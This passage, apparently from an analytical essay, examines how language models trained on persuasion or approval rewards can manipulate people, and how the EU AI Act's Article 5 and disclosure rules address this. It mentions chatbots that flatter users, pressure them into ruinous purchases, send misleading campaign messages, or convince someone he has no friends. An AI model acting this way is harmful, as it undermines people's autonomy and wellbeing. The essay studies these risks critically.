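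Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. On his account, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so technology can manipulate people by enabling injustice. It also seems possible for someone to act manipulatively without anyone's behaviour being manipulated. A developer may be manipulative in Klenk's sense, because she doesn't care whether her methods reveal reasons, while our user votes for the tax because of good reasons that she understood. It would be hard to find an injustice that explains the user's vote.

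Others can share responsibility with the developer. Tarsney gives the example of a political campaign that uses a language model to write individual text messages, some of which are misleading without anyone on the staff knowing. The developer chose the reward, but the campaign chose the model, wrote the prompt and sent the messages without reading them.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

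El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. "Process" here means how a message influences a person, not how a developer trained the model. On many accounts, manipulation always causes some process harm, because it fails to respect people's ability to decide for themselves. It may also cause outcome harm, as when a chatbot convinces someone that he has no friends and he then hurts himself.

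Rational persuasion can have a harmful outcome too. In one of their examples, someone hears good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal and does so, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The meal harms the child, but nothing was wrong with how the arguments persuaded that person.

Both copies of the fuller reply influence our user through the same relevant facts. If the city adopts the tax and it goes badly, each copy has contributed equally to the result.

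In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the penalty for forbidden strategies reduced harm from the process, but it would not have discouraged an honest speech that convinced the juror to convict an innocent man. El-Sayed and colleagues think existing safeguards have the opposite gap, because they prioritize harmful outcomes over harmful processes.

### What the rules look at

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a), which covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, significant harm must also be reasonably likely, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Article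 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on them, which Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as non-binding.

The words "objective, or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to distort people's behaviour. But the word "purposefully" still limits which techniques count. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines apply it to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence or control someone's behaviour, and incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

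Training history could therefore matter as evidence. If a chatbot pressured people into ruinous purchases, the fact that it was rewarded for purchases would help show that the pressure wasn't accidental. This might be harder to show for a chatbot that learned to flatter people from thumbs-up ratings. In both cases, though, the reward would help answer a yes-or-no question about the system. A more specific reward wouldn't make the offence more serious under Article 5(1)(a).

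The Act also doesn't apply to a system's development, including training, before the system goes on the market or into service, according to the guidelines described in Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A developer who rewarded a model in her laboratory only for changing beliefs wouldn't break this rule. If she then released the model, the fuller land-tax reply would almost certainly be lawful, because it uses no forbidden technique and is unlikely to cause significant harm.

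Tarsney mentions a California disclosure law, SB 1001, as an example of a "bot or not" rule, which requires a label on AI-generated content. Tarsney wants the label to also identify the exact model and give access to the prompt and the full unedited output. The prompt would show whether someone had asked the model to mislead people, but our user could not tell from any of this what the training had rewarded.

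Developers' own advice can address training more directly. For example, Han and colleagues warn against judging a release by predicted hearts alone. This limits how much a developer relies on one reward, but it doesn't rank rewards by how directly they measure persuasion. Article 5 and the disclosure rules don't rank them that way either.

A label stating which reward a model was trained on would be a simple addition to Tarsney's proposals, and it would help readers who can't check a reply themselves. It wouldn't protect them from techniques they know about but can't resist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on subliminal techniques applies even in such cases. The label could also mislead readers if they dismissed sound arguments from a model trained to persuade and stopped checking the replies of models trained only on approval.
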